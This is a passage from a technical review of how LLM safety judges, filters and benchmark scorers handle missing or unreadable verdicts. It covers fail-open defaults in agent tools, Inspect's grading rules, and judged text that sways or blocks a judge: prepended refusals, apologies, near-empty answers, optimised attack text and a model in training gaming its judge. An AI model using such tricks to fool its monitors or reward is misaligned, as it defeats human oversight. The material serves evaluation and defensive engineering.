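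Researchers with existing forced-choice data may not need to collect it all again. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 items with both a forced choice and a response set were enough to estimate how raters break ties. Judges chosen with that estimate did almost as well as judges chosen with full knowledge of raters' tie-breaking.

### Forced choice or an "uncertain" label

Forced choice has practical advantages. Every item gets a label, the attack success rate has a single value, and readers can compare studies that follow the same rules. It also keeps a judge from skipping difficult cases. Without it, a judge that labelled 60 easy items correctly and called the other 40 "uncertain" would have perfect accuracy on the items it decided.

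Judges also use middle labels at very different rates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges label 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions as safe, unsafe or dual-use. Claude Haiku 4.5 called 14% of them dual-use, and Gemma 3 27B called 59%. If dual-use counts as safe, Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 72% and 71% of the requests safe, but counting it as unsafe lowers those figures to 13% and 45%. The study had no correct labels for these requests, so it cannot show which judge used the middle label best.

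A clear definition should reduce this problem. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a "Maybe" option with an instruction to choose it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. This works for gaps in the policy, but a judge might also choose "Maybe" because it lacks information or because only part of the text is harmful. If the judge gave its reason in a separate field, the developer would know whether to clarify the policy, supply more context or write a rule for mixed content.

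An "uncertain" label also lets researchers report the attack success rate as a range. If 20 of 100 responses are UNSAFE and another 10 are uncertain, the rate is between 20% and 30%. When two models' ranges overlap, forcing the judge to choose would make their ranking depend partly on how it breaks ties; otherwise, the order is the same however the uncertain responses are counted. A live filter has to allow or block each item, but it can first send the uncertain ones to a stronger judge or a person.

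## What a program does when it finds no verdict

Sometimes a judge gives no label, not even "uncertain", because it refused, reached its output limit or lost its connection. The program still has to handle the item, so it applies a default rule. Some developers choose that rule carefully, while others leave it as whatever the last line of a function returns.

### Seven default rules

| Default rule | What it assumes about items without a verdict |
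|---|---|
| Count as safe | None of them is harmful |
| Count as unsafe | All of them are harmful, or enough of them to justify the false alarms |
| Exclude | They would have had the same mix of verdicts as the rest |
| Retry | The failure happened by chance, and a new attempt will give the verdict that the first one should have given |
| Try a looser extraction rule | The judge reached a verdict and only wrote it in the wrong form |
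| Send to a person | Someone is available in time and applies the same criteria as the judge |
| Stop the run | The failure may affect other items too, and a delay costs less than a wrong result |

The first three rules set the result directly. The judge in the earlier example marked 15 of 75 responses UNSAFE and refused to assess another 25. The unsafe share is 15% if the program counts the refusals as safe, 20% if it excludes them and 40% if it counts them as unsafe. In the formula for the share over all items, these rules set m, the unsafe share among the missing items, to 0, a and 1 respectively.

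A program that finds no verdict can retry the request, loosen the extraction rule or ask a person, but each of these can fail too. The second request may time out like the first, and the reviewer may be unavailable. The program therefore still needs a last step for items that remain without a verdict. A looser extraction rule can also produce wrong verdicts, as loose keyword searches do, and nobody can later tell its verdicts from ordinary ones unless the program marks them.

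A program can respond differently depending on why the verdict is missing. For example, it might retry after a dropped connection but send a judge's refusal straight to a person.

### The argument for failing closed

A live filter or permission check can't exclude an item, because the text either reaches the user or doesn't. The case for blocking when there is no verdict rests on four premises:

1. A missing verdict is not evidence that the item is safe.
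2. Some of the items without a verdict are harmful.
3. Letting a harmful item through costs more than blocking a harmless one.
4. The person whose item the filter blocks can try again or find another way.

The first premise is hard to dispute because the check never took place. An unchecked item is probably harmless because most items are, but that was already true before anyone installed the filter.

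Some harmful texts will almost always get no verdict, but how many matters. The share can be higher than among ordinary texts, because harmful text can itself make a judge refuse. An attacker may also be able to raise it. If a filter lets text through when it finds no verdict, the attacker only has to keep the judge from giving one, rather than get it to label a harmful text safe.

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) defends the third premise in the case of a filter that checks programmers' prompts for passwords, personal data and confidential business information before they reach a coding agent. The paper argues that a missed prompt exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer".

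The objection about availability applies to the fourth premise, which is the weakest. If the company hosting the judge has an hour-long outage, a fail-closed filter blocks everything during that time, and nearly all of it is harmless. For a chatbot, this means lost business. For a service that passes on urgent medical questions, blocking could do harm, so the third premise fails as well. A backup judge from another company reduces the problem. An agent could also keep working with limited powers during an outage, such as reading files but not deleting them.

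Another objection is that people learn to get around a check that often blocks them for no good reason. They may turn it off, move to a tool without one, or approve every request if the program lets them override it. The check then stops protecting them even from items it would have judged correctly. This objection is strong when a filter often fails to get a verdict, but it is also a reason to fix those failures.

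### The cost threshold

The second and third premises can be combined in one calculation. Let p be the chance that an item without a verdict is unsafe. On average,

cost of allowing = p × cost of a miss

cost of blocking = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Blocking is the better choice when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

which is the same as

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

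If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block items without a verdict when more than 1 in 21 of them (about 4.8%) are unsafe.

The value of p depends on why the verdict is missing, so using the unsafe share of all items would be a mistake. Suppose 1% of all requests are harmful. If a network fault caused the missing verdict, p is probably about 1% too, and allowing the item does less expected harm under these assumptions. If the judge refused, p might be 30%, and the filter should block the item. A developer can estimate p for each cause by having people label a sample of items with no verdict.

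The threshold also depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At p = 1%, blocking is the better choice only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible when an agent is about to delete a production database.

Human review is most useful near the threshold. At p = 1/21, allowing and blocking both have an expected loss of about 0.95, so asking a person who is reliably right is worthwhile if the review itself adds a smaller loss than that. At p = 0.5%, allowing has an expected loss of only 0.1, and few reviews add less than that.

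With the same costs, the objection about bypassing can change which choice is better. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. It has no verdict for 200 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and it judges the rest correctly. Here p is 5%, just above the threshold. Failing open lets 10 harmful requests through and costs 200. Failing closed blocks 190 harmless requests and costs 190. But if the blocks annoy one user in 20 enough to switch the filter off, about five harmful requests a day get through unchecked, and the total cost of failing closed rises to about 280. The simple threshold ignores this effect, so it is slightly too low whenever users can opt out.

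### Two filters with cautious defaults

PolicyGuard fails closed. It blocks the prompt if the judge takes longer than a set time (ten seconds by default), the request fails, the output is not valid JSON, or the decision is not one of the allowed values. Checks should rarely reach the time limit, since in tests half finished within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds.

The rule that blocks a prompt when the judge's JSON is invalid would matter much more. In the main test, only 834 of the judge's 927 outputs were valid JSON. Park and colleagues used a looser extraction rule to recover decisions from the other 93 instead of blocking those prompts. With those decisions included, PolicyGuard stopped 96.5% of the 368 sensitive prompts and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the 559 harmless ones. If the 93 had the same mix of sensitive and harmless prompts as the whole test, blocking them all would have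 raised the false-alarm rate to about 13%. The published rate therefore comes from a program that blocks less readily than the one in the design.

A judge that follows the format mostly avoids this problem. Given the same policy and prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 8B produced valid JSON every time, but they stopped fewer of the sensitive prompts (86.4% and 89.7%, respectively).

NeMo Guardrails also has a cautious default in at least one place. According to NVIDIA, a helper function that looks for a field such as "Response Harm" in the judge's output returns "harmful" if parsing fails.

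A cautious default can turn into a permissive one when a program reuses it for a different question. The toolkit's keyword function treats "yes" as unsafe and "no" as safe, which suits a question such as "Should this be blocked?" Its fact-checking step uses the same function, but there "yes" is the good answer, so the program inverts the result. Suppose the function returned "unsafe" whenever it found no keyword:

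| Judge's output | Result of the keyword function | Fact check after inversion |
|---|---|---|
| yes | Unsafe | Pass |
| no | Safe | Fail |
| (empty) | Unsafe, by default | Pass |

A default that blocks an empty output in a safety check would approve it in the fact check, where yes and no are swapped. NVIDIA does not document the function's default, so this is a design risk, not a known bug. The two meanings are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's documentation defines a result of True as safe, but its note on the inversion treats False as safe. A separate value for "no verdict" would solve the problem, because swapping yes and no would not change it.

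### Fail-open code in agent systems

Many programs have less careful defaults. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 496 places where the code calls a language model and acts on the reply. For each place, one AI agent described what the call had to achieve. A second agent, which never saw the code, used that description to list the conditions the program should enforce. Other agents extracted the conditions the code actually enforced and compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every step, sometimes by sampling.

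The code did not fully meet 1,697 of the 2,699 expected conditions. The researchers classify 146 of these gaps, in 30 of the systems, as *fail-open handling*, meaning that the program carries on with a default when it should reject an invalid reply.

The figure of 146 does not mean that 146 safety checks let everything through. Only 50 of the 496 places use a label or score from the model to control what the program does, and the study left out judges in benchmarks. The category also includes defaults that a security engineer might like. For example, the assistant JARVIS makes no tool call unless the reply contains "yes".

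Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, lets users turn on a check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unparseable, or if the request fails, the function that runs the check returns "allow". Five of the function's six return paths allow the call, and only a reply that the program can parse can deny it.

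Two later parts of Gemini CLI would block the call if the check reported an error, but the check returns an ordinary "allow" when it fails, so they don't block it. This is a good reason to keep a missing verdict separate from the decision for as long as possible. "Ask the user", which was already one of the check's possible answers, would also have been a sensible default.

STORM, a research tool that writes articles, uses a model to check whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt tells the model to answer "Yes." or "No." with a numbered reason, but the code only tests whether the reply begins with "No", so it would also reject a topic if the model wrote "Nothing here is inappropriate". Any other reply approves the topic, including a lower-case "no", an empty reply and a refusal to discuss the topic. The same function rejects the topic when it catches a software error, which suggests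 that nobody thought of an unexpected reply as a failure.

Weng and colleagues found that 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps were exploitable, meaning that a bad reply, caused by an attacker or by the model's own error, could lead to a harmful effect. They also found that enforcing the missing condition would not have fully prevented the harm in any of the 23. In one, it would have left a narrower route open, and in the other 22, the harm did not depend on the fail-open default. By comparison, the study found 138 gaps where a program carried out an action without checking that it was among those the program had offered. Of these, 26 were exploitable, and enforcing the condition would have fully prevented the harm in 19.

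These figures suggest that developers with limited time should first check what their agents are allowed to do. They are weaker evidence that failing open is harmless, because the researchers excluded gaps that only matter under non-default settings. That seems to exclude gaps in Gemini CLI's check, which users have to turn on, even though users who turn on a security check are relying on it.

Weng and colleagues advise developers to fail closed on every path and to make sure the program acts on the verdict it gets. In tests of the browser agent Skyvern, the policy check denied a click every time, but the code that performed the click never read the decision, so no default rule could have prevented the click.

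### Why a benchmark needs a different rule

A filter is meant to limit the harm from wrong decisions, so it makes sense to treat a doubtful item as unsafe. A benchmark estimates how often items are unsafe, and the true rate does not depend on which mistake does more harm. Counting every missing verdict as UNSAFE would make the estimate too high unless all the items without verdicts really were unsafe.

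It can also distort comparisons. Suppose the judge marks 10% of the responses it assesses as UNSAFE for each of two models, but coverage is 99% for model A and 92% for model B:

| Missing verdicts count as | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAFE | 10.9% | 17.2% |
| SAFE | 9.9% | 9.2% |

Which model looks safer depends only on the program's default rule for missing verdicts. Model B may just have written longer answers, which made the judge run out of space before giving a verdict.

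Whether a default is "conservative", as researchers sometimes say in its defense, depends on what they want to show. Counting missing verdicts as unsafe is cautious in a paper that claims a model is safe, but in a paper that presents a new attack, it makes the attack look stronger.

Unlike a filter, a benchmark usually doesn't need its verdicts immediately, so researchers can retry failed requests, raise the length limit, use a second judge or read the remaining items themselves. If some verdicts are still missing, they can publish the rate under both extreme assumptions, along with the coverage. For the judge that refused 25 of 100 responses, the range would be 15% to 40%.

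The choice of default matters little when almost every output contains a readable verdict. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* specifies in advance that if the program can't parse the judge's output as JSON, it searches the text for one of the permitted labels and does not ask the judge again. If it finds none, it records "unknown", which counts as a safety failure by the tested model. None of the 72,620 outputs was recorded as "unknown", so counting unknowns as safe or excluding them would have given the same results.

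The perfect coverage is weaker evidence that the looser search works, because an output would count as covered even if the search misread its label. A careless rule could, for example, confuse two of this study's labels, "harmful" and "mixed_gibberish_harmful". Reporting how many verdicts came from each step would show how much the study relied on the search.

In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge more than 62,000 responses to RedVox, a benchmark of harmful and stereotyping requests, many of them spoken. OpenAI's moderation system flagged about 300 items (0.5%), which went unjudged. The researchers read 50 of these, found every response safe, and then labelled all the flagged items safe by default. The harmful requests may have triggered the flags, since the judge received them together with the responses.

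Reading a sample is much better than assuming an answer. If the 50 items were a random sample, finding none unsafe would still be compatible with up to about 6% of the flagged items being unsafe, or around 17 of the 300. Even if all 300 had been unsafe, the overall rate would have risen by only about half a percentage point. Savoldi and colleagues also report that the flagged items were spread evenly across models and languages, so these items should hardly affect comparisons. They argue that speech models are not safe enough, so a default of "safe" works against their conclusion.

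### How Inspect scores a failed judgment

Inspect's default handling depends on what failed. A format error by the tested model counts as a wrong answer, while an unreadable grade from the judge leaves the item unscored. If the scoring code breaks or a request to the judge keeps failing, Inspect records an error, and by default the first error stops the whole run.

UK AISI illustrates the effect with four samples:

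| Sample | What happened | Counts toward accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | Yes, as 1 |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | Yes, as 0 |
| 3 | Error during scoring | No |
| 4 | Unreadable grade from the judge | No |

If the user has told Inspect to continue after errors, it reports an accuracy of 1/2, or 0.5, along with counts of two scored samples and one unscored sample. It also stores the error with sample 3. These details are useful because the accuracy over all four samples could have been anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

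Inspect retries failed requests to a judge but does not ask again when it receives an unreadable grade. Users can choose to retry after an error, but this may rerun the whole sample, in which case the judge assesses a new response from the tested model instead of the one that caused the error.

Rerunning samples after scoring errors could bias a safety test, because the model generates a new response each time. Suppose a model responds harmfully 20% of the time, and half of its harmful responses cause a scoring error. In 100 first attempts, there are 80 safe responses, 10 harmful ones with a verdict and 10 errors. If Inspect reruns the errors until it gets verdicts, the measured rate of harmful responses approaches 10/90, or about 11%. Saving the original response and rerunning only the judge would avoid this bias.

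Repeated runs can also hide missing verdicts. Inspect can run each sample several times, and it calls each run an *epoch*. It normally averages a sample's scores before counting how many samples it scored. If a sample has one correct epoch and one unscored epoch, its average is 1.0, and Inspect counts the sample as scored. In a test with two epochs, half the verdicts could therefore be missing while the summary shows complete coverage. The log still holds the original scores for each epoch, so a researcher can calculate the true coverage.

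Inspect did not always leave unreadable grades unscored. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) dates that change to 8 July 2026. Several related changes came within about two months:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change for judges' grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.242 | 29 June | Inspect stops misreading lower-case grades, invisible formatting marks and words that end in "grade" |
| 0.3.245 | 8 July | An unreadable grade is unscored instead of INCORRECT |
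| 0.3.259 | 16 August | A final grade that the instructions never offered is unscored, where Inspect previously used an earlier grade from the judge's reasoning |
| 0.3.262 | 2 September | "GRADE: CI" is unscored instead of correct, and a panel of judges needs a strict majority |

Since the July change, Inspect no longer counts an unreadable grade as a wrong answer by the tested model. If a judge marked 60 answers correct and 30 incorrect, and its other 10 grades were unreadable, the old rule gave an accuracy of 60%. The new rule leaves out the 10 unreadable grades and gives 66.7%. The old rule made a model look less safe on tests where "correct" meant that it had refused a harmful request, but safer on tests where "correct" meant that an attack had succeeded, because a missing verdict was then recorded as a failed attack.

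The September change affects panels, in which several judges grade the same answer. Previously, the most common grade won, and the order of the judges broke ties. If one of three judges gave no readable grade and the other two disagreed, the result depended on which of those two was listed first. Inspect now leaves such an item unscored, though users can still select the old rule.

Two published Inspect results from 2026 may therefore differ only because the researchers used different versions. UK AISI warns that rescoring old logs under the August rule may change both the results and the number of scored samples. To compare an older run with a newer one, researchers should score both sets of logs with the same version.

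## Judged text that interferes with the verdict

The judge reads the judged text as part of its prompt, so the wording of that text can affect what the judge writes, and sometimes whether it gives a verdict at all. This can happen without bad intent, for example when a chatbot apologises before giving a harmful answer. It can also happen because an attacker, or a model in training, has found wording that gets a better verdict.

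The judged text can interfere in three ways:

- **Label copying.** The text contains something that looks like a verdict, the judge repeats it, and the extraction rule mistakes it for the judge's own.
- **Swaying the judge.** The text leads the judge to a wrong assessment, which the program then reads correctly.
- **Verdict blocking.** The text makes the judge refuse, run out of space or write something unreadable, so the default rule decides.

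| Route | What fails | What the saved output shows | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label copying | The extraction rule | The judge's verdict differs from the recorded one | A rule that reads only the judge's own verdict |
| Swaying the judge | The judge | A clear verdict that is wrong | A better judge, rubric or training |
| Verdict blocking | The judge gives no usable output | No label | A suitable default rule |

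An extraction rule normally searches only the judge's output, so a label in the judged text doesn't affect extraction unless the judge repeats it. Suppose a chatbot's response is a film review that ends with a grade, and the judge quotes that line before giving its own grade. A rule that takes the first grade will record the film's grade instead of the judge's. Only the rule needs to change. It can take the last grade, or read a separate verdict field that never contains quotations.

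*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises the possibility of verdict blocking, in which an attacker confuses a judge into writing text where the program expects a number. No extraction rule can recover a verdict that the judge never gave. A fail-closed filter would block the attacker's text, but someone who can insert text into other people's documents could then get those documents blocked too. In training, the cautious default is to give no reward when the verdict is missing, so that a model gains nothing by confusing its judge.

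Neither repair helps if the judged text sways the judge. The judge still gives a label and the program reads it correctly, so the default rule never applies. The final verdict may be the same as with a copied label, so a reader needs the raw output to tell the two cases apart.

### Inspect's protections

UK AISI describes three precautions in Inspect against a model steering its own grade. One is to take the last grade in the judge's output, so a grade the judge copied earlier from the submission (the tested model's answer) doesn't count. But if the judge stops before giving its own grade, the copied grade may be the last one.

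The other two precautions change the judge's prompt. They are meant to keep the judge from mistaking text inside the submission for instructions or for the end of the submission.

Inspect puts the question, the submission and the grading criterion between markers that show where each begins and ends. Every marker carries a random eight-character hexadecimal code, which Inspect creates for each grading request after the model has written its submission. To fake a marker in its submission, a model would have to guess the code, with about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The prompt instructs the judge to treat any marker without the code as part of the text, and to treat the task and submission as data to grade, not as instructions.

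The code is practically impossible to forge, but it works only if the judge follows the instruction about it. Even a correctly marked submission can sway the judge. The default prompts are also about 150 tokens longer than before, and Inspect can't reuse a judge's earlier responses because every prompt is now different. Rescoring an old log may not give exactly the same grades.

The third precaution is for templates that use fixed markers, which a model could learn and copy. Before building the prompt, Inspect alters any copies of these markers in the submission and other inserted fields so that they no longer exactly match the template's. UK AISI calls this "only a partial defense". A judge can still read an altered marker as the end of the data, and Inspect does not alter look-alikes made from slightly different characters.

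UK AISI recommends adding the random code to custom templates for stronger protection, because they don't get it automatically. But its example of a custom template, which tests whether a model reinforces a user's false beliefs, has fixed markers and no code, so anyone who copies it gets only the weaker protection. UK AISI's description includes no test results, so it is unclear how much each precaution helps.

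### Apologies and longer answers

A text can sway a judge even when nobody intends it to. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families on answers to 576 safety-related prompts. The judges had to pick the safer of two answers or call a tie.

In one test, judges compared two answers that were identical except for a superficial change to one, such as an apology added at the start. In another version, a model reworded one answer at greater length without changing its meaning. A reliable judge would call a tie every time. The table gives the net win rate of the changed answer for six of the judges. A score of +100 means the judge always chose the changed answer, and −100 means it always chose the original.

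| Judge | Added apology | Longer wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −12 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | +8 |

Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the apology. Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so judges may have learned to associate apologies with safety. Longer wording had less effect, and most judges that reacted to it preferred the shorter answer, contrary to the common belief that judges reward length. Command R preferred longer wording, but this is weak evidence because it had written the longer versions itself.

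The effects were much smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two models after the researchers had changed all of one model's answers. An apology moved that model's win rate by more than two percentage points for nine judges, and by 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Longer wording moved it by less than 2.5 points for every judge. The order of the two answers mattered most, with shifts of up to 29 points, so anyone using such comparisons should run each pair in both orders.

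A judge's agreement with human raters poorly predicted whether these changes would alter its verdicts. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain apologies, a judge that only checks for apologies will often agree with the raters.

### A newer test with safe and unsafe labels

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar test on verdicts of safe or unsafe, which are closer to what filters and jailbreak benchmarks use. They took 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, added fixed sentences before or after each one, and counted how often a correct verdict became wrong. To see how often verdicts changed by chance, they had most of the judges score the original responses three times.

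Additions to the harmful text hardly changed most judges' verdicts, but a few judges were vulnerable to a particular kind of addition. A brief refusal placed before the harmful text turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts into "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The guard model Llama Guard 4 was most sensitive to a claim that the text had a legitimate purpose, which changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts. For another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, no addition changed more than 1.2% of correct verdicts, less than its verdicts varied by chance.

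Asking the same judge again made little difference. A majority vote over three attempts lowered GPT-4o-mini's error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard repeated nearly all of its errors every time.

Changing the grading prompt helped far more. A shorter rubric, which instructed GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, cut the rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt's explanation that a refusal followed by harmful details was unsafe had not been enough. Both prompts asked for the same two yes-or-no answers in the same format, so the improvement almost certainly came from the judge's grading rather than from how the program read its answers.

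A refusal or a claimed purpose is arguably more than a change of style, since each adds a new statement. Additions that changed only the tone had a much smaller effect, reversing 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard's. Some additions made judges more accurate. For example, adding a moralising remark at the end led Llama Guard to catch 16 harmful responses that it had missed.

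Human reviewers checked 100 of the changed verdicts and attributed 90 to judge errors and ten to wrong labels in the original benchmark. The responses came from four old models, and about 60% of them broke off mid-sentence, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The large differences between judges are more informative, because they mean a developer has to test the particular judge and prompt that a system will use.

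### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a failure that occurs when the judged text has almost no content. The judges saw a question, a reference solution and an answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers submitted ten near-empty answers to questions from five reasoning benchmarks. These included a lone punctuation mark and a generic opening phrase, and the correct verdict was "no" in every case.

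On average, Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. But Claude's rate reached 57.7% for one answer on one benchmark.

The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. In a separate test on 2,500 ordinary answers, the program could read between 99.8% and 100% of each judge's verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B, which judged empty answers very badly, agreed closely with people on a subset of the ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

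Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the failure to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer they are given. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero when the researchers removed the question from the prompt. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need to see the question, so removing it is not always an option.

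The most effective remedy was further training. The researchers cut 20,000 model-written answers to their first sentence, labelled them as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the near-empty answers on average, although none of those answers were in the added examples. Its agreement with people on ordinary answers remained high, at 0.90.

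Simpler remedies were less dependable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five votes lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. A list of banned phrases would be incomplete, because the researchers found that similar phrases also worked. Rejecting all very short answers would also reject some correct ones, since the answer to a maths problem may be a single digit.

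### Deliberate attacks and defences

Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their review and selected 45, eight of which study attacks on judges. In two of the eight, the attacker corrupts the judge's training data or rubric before the judge sees the text it will evaluate. Altering 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's score in one study. In the other, subtle changes to a rubric lowered accuracy on harmlessness judgments by up to 27.9%, while the judge still did well on the benchmark used to check it.

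The other six manipulate what the judge reads when it gives its verdict. The most successful used text that a program had optimised against a judge. It got the attacker's preferred verdict in 89% to 99% of attempts on average. Three methods for detecting such text missed between 40% and 100% of it.

Panels of different models offer better protection. In one reviewed study, attackers got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, but a panel of seven varied models cut their success rate to 10% to 19%. Repeated votes by one judge help less because every vote shares the same weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also got their best results from a panel of three, chosen partly because two of its members had opposite biases about answer order. That panel was still sensitive to apologies and answer order.

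A better prompt template may also make judges more resistant to attack. In a study of 12 judge models, the choice of template alone changed resistance by up to 40 percentage points. The best defences in that study were splitting the input into different tokens and having another model look for manipulation. However, changing the tokens made judges less accurate on ordinary text, and using another model was expensive.

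### How much of the evidence concerns extraction

Nearly all measurements of interference cover cases where the text sways the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues describe none of the eight attacks as aimed at the program that reads the verdict. This may be partly because they favoured leading journals and conferences when selecting papers, and extraction bugs are more likely to appear in a software changelog.

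Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used a coding agent to search ten agent benchmarks for ways to score well without doing the tasks. The agent found 219 flaws, and the researchers rank judge manipulation and weak string matching among the least severe types. Weak string matching contributed to the main exploit on one benchmark, and judge manipulation contributed to none. But the researchers list a language-model judge for only one of the ten benchmarks, so the result offers little reassurance about safety benchmarks that depend on judges. The benchmarks that stayed secure after repairs shared several features, including structured output parsing.

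In ordinary use, extraction seems to work well when the text has a clear verdict line. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) used three models to reread other models' full analyses of whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Where an analysis had a verdict line, the rereaders typically agreed with it in 97% to nearly 100% of cases, and the choice of method hardly changed the typical score. The exception was an altered model that wrote "vulnerable" for both pieces of code in 99% of the pairs. The rereaders agreed with its verdict lines only about two-thirds of the time, and reading its full analyses raised its score from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18.

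AI judges can be unreliable even when verdict extraction is almost perfect. In *Context Over Content*, the program extracted a verdict from all 18,240 judgments, but the judges were more lenient when their prompts mentioned the consequences of their verdicts.

These figures don't prove that label copying is rare, because ordinary judged texts seldom contain verdicts of their own, and a program that records a copied label still reports full coverage. Few researchers seem to have tested for label copying directly. Developers can do so easily by including some harmless texts that contain grades, like the film review, and comparing each recorded verdict with the conclusion in the judge's raw output.

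## How extraction rules change reported safety figures

A benchmark's counts of unsafe and missing verdicts are enough to show how far the default rule can move its published rate.

### Three rates from one set of verdicts

Suppose a benchmark has n items. The program records UNSAFE for u of them and finds no verdict for m. (Here m is a number of items, whereas earlier it stood for a share.) The unsafe rate is

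- u / n if missing verdicts count as safe
- u / (n − m) if the program excludes them
- (u + m) / n if missing verdicts count as unsafe

If the recorded verdicts are right, the true rate is between u / n and (u + m) / n. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020), a statistics paper that covers experiments with missing outcomes, calls such limits best-case and worst-case bounds. They differ by m / n, the share of items without a verdict.

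In this invented example, a judge assesses 1,000 responses from each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as UNSAFE | 90 | 120 |
| No verdict | 100 | 0 |
| Unsafe rate, missing count as safe | 9% | 12% |
| Unsafe rate, missing excluded | 10% | 12% |
| Unsafe rate, missing count as unsafe | 19% | 12% |

Model A looks safer than model B unless missing verdicts count as unsafe. Excluding them means assuming that 10% of the responses without verdicts are unsafe, the same rate as among the responses with verdicts. If the judge refused to assess many harmful responses, 60 of the 100 responses without verdicts might be unsafe. Model A's true rate would then be (90 + 60) / 1,000 = 15%, and exclusion would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

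The two models tie if exactly 30 of the 100 missing responses are unsafe, so calling model A safer assumes that fewer than 30 are. That assumption is plausible if a network fault lost the verdicts, but much less plausible if the judge refused to give them.

Judging more responses doesn't resolve the uncertainty caused by missing verdicts. With 10,000 responses instead of 1,000, the random error in the measured rate would shrink to about a third, but if 10% of verdicts were still missing, the lowest and highest possible rates would still be 10 points apart.

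### The effect on models with low rates

Missing verdicts matter most when unsafe responses are rare, as *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates. The study tested how much a judge's prompt affects a benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, using 12 prompts with the same definition of harm but different wording. Zhang excluded the 4.6% of the judge's outputs that the program could not parse, but also checked the results with those outputs counted as safe and then as harmful. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between a model's highest and lowest harmful rates across the prompts.

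| Tested model | Counted as safe | Excluded | Counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| GLM-5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.5 |

The default rule makes almost no difference for DeepSeek V3, but counting missing verdicts as harmful more than doubles the gap for MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1. These were the two safest models in the main analysis, with harmful rates of 5.2% or less under every prompt, so the share of missing verdicts, at a few percent, can be as large as the harmful rate.

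The check's figures seem to come from a side experiment with three judges, and they don't match the main results, where GLM-5's gap is 18.6 points. Zhang's main finding is probably still sound, because rewording the prompt moved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate from 13.3% to 37.5%, and losing about 5% of the verdicts would not normally cause a change that large.

### A reliability score that depends on malformed JSON

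In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), which judge ranks last depends on how missing verdicts are handled. The researchers had judges check records of agents' actions against a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving an exception to the start, and had three people confirm that each new version was equivalent. A reliable judge should give the same verdict under both versions. The study's flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after rewording, minus the share that change when the judge gets the same prompt again.

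The researchers requested JSON in the prompt, parsed the output leniently, and retried up to twice. They did not enforce a schema, partly because Gemini 3 Flash accepted the JSON-mode setting but still returned prose.

Gemini returned malformed JSON for 55 of its 300 items under the original policy, so the researchers dropped those items. The other 245, with three equivalent rewordings each, gave 735 comparisons. In 153 of these, the judge's output after the rewording was unreadable. The published counts allow at least four flip rates:

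| Treatment of unreadable outputs | Comparisons | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None count as flips, dropped items included | 900 | about 5% |
| All excluded | 582 | 7.6% |
| The 153 count as flips | 735 | 26.6% |
| The 153 and all comparisons for dropped items count as flips | 900 | about 40% |

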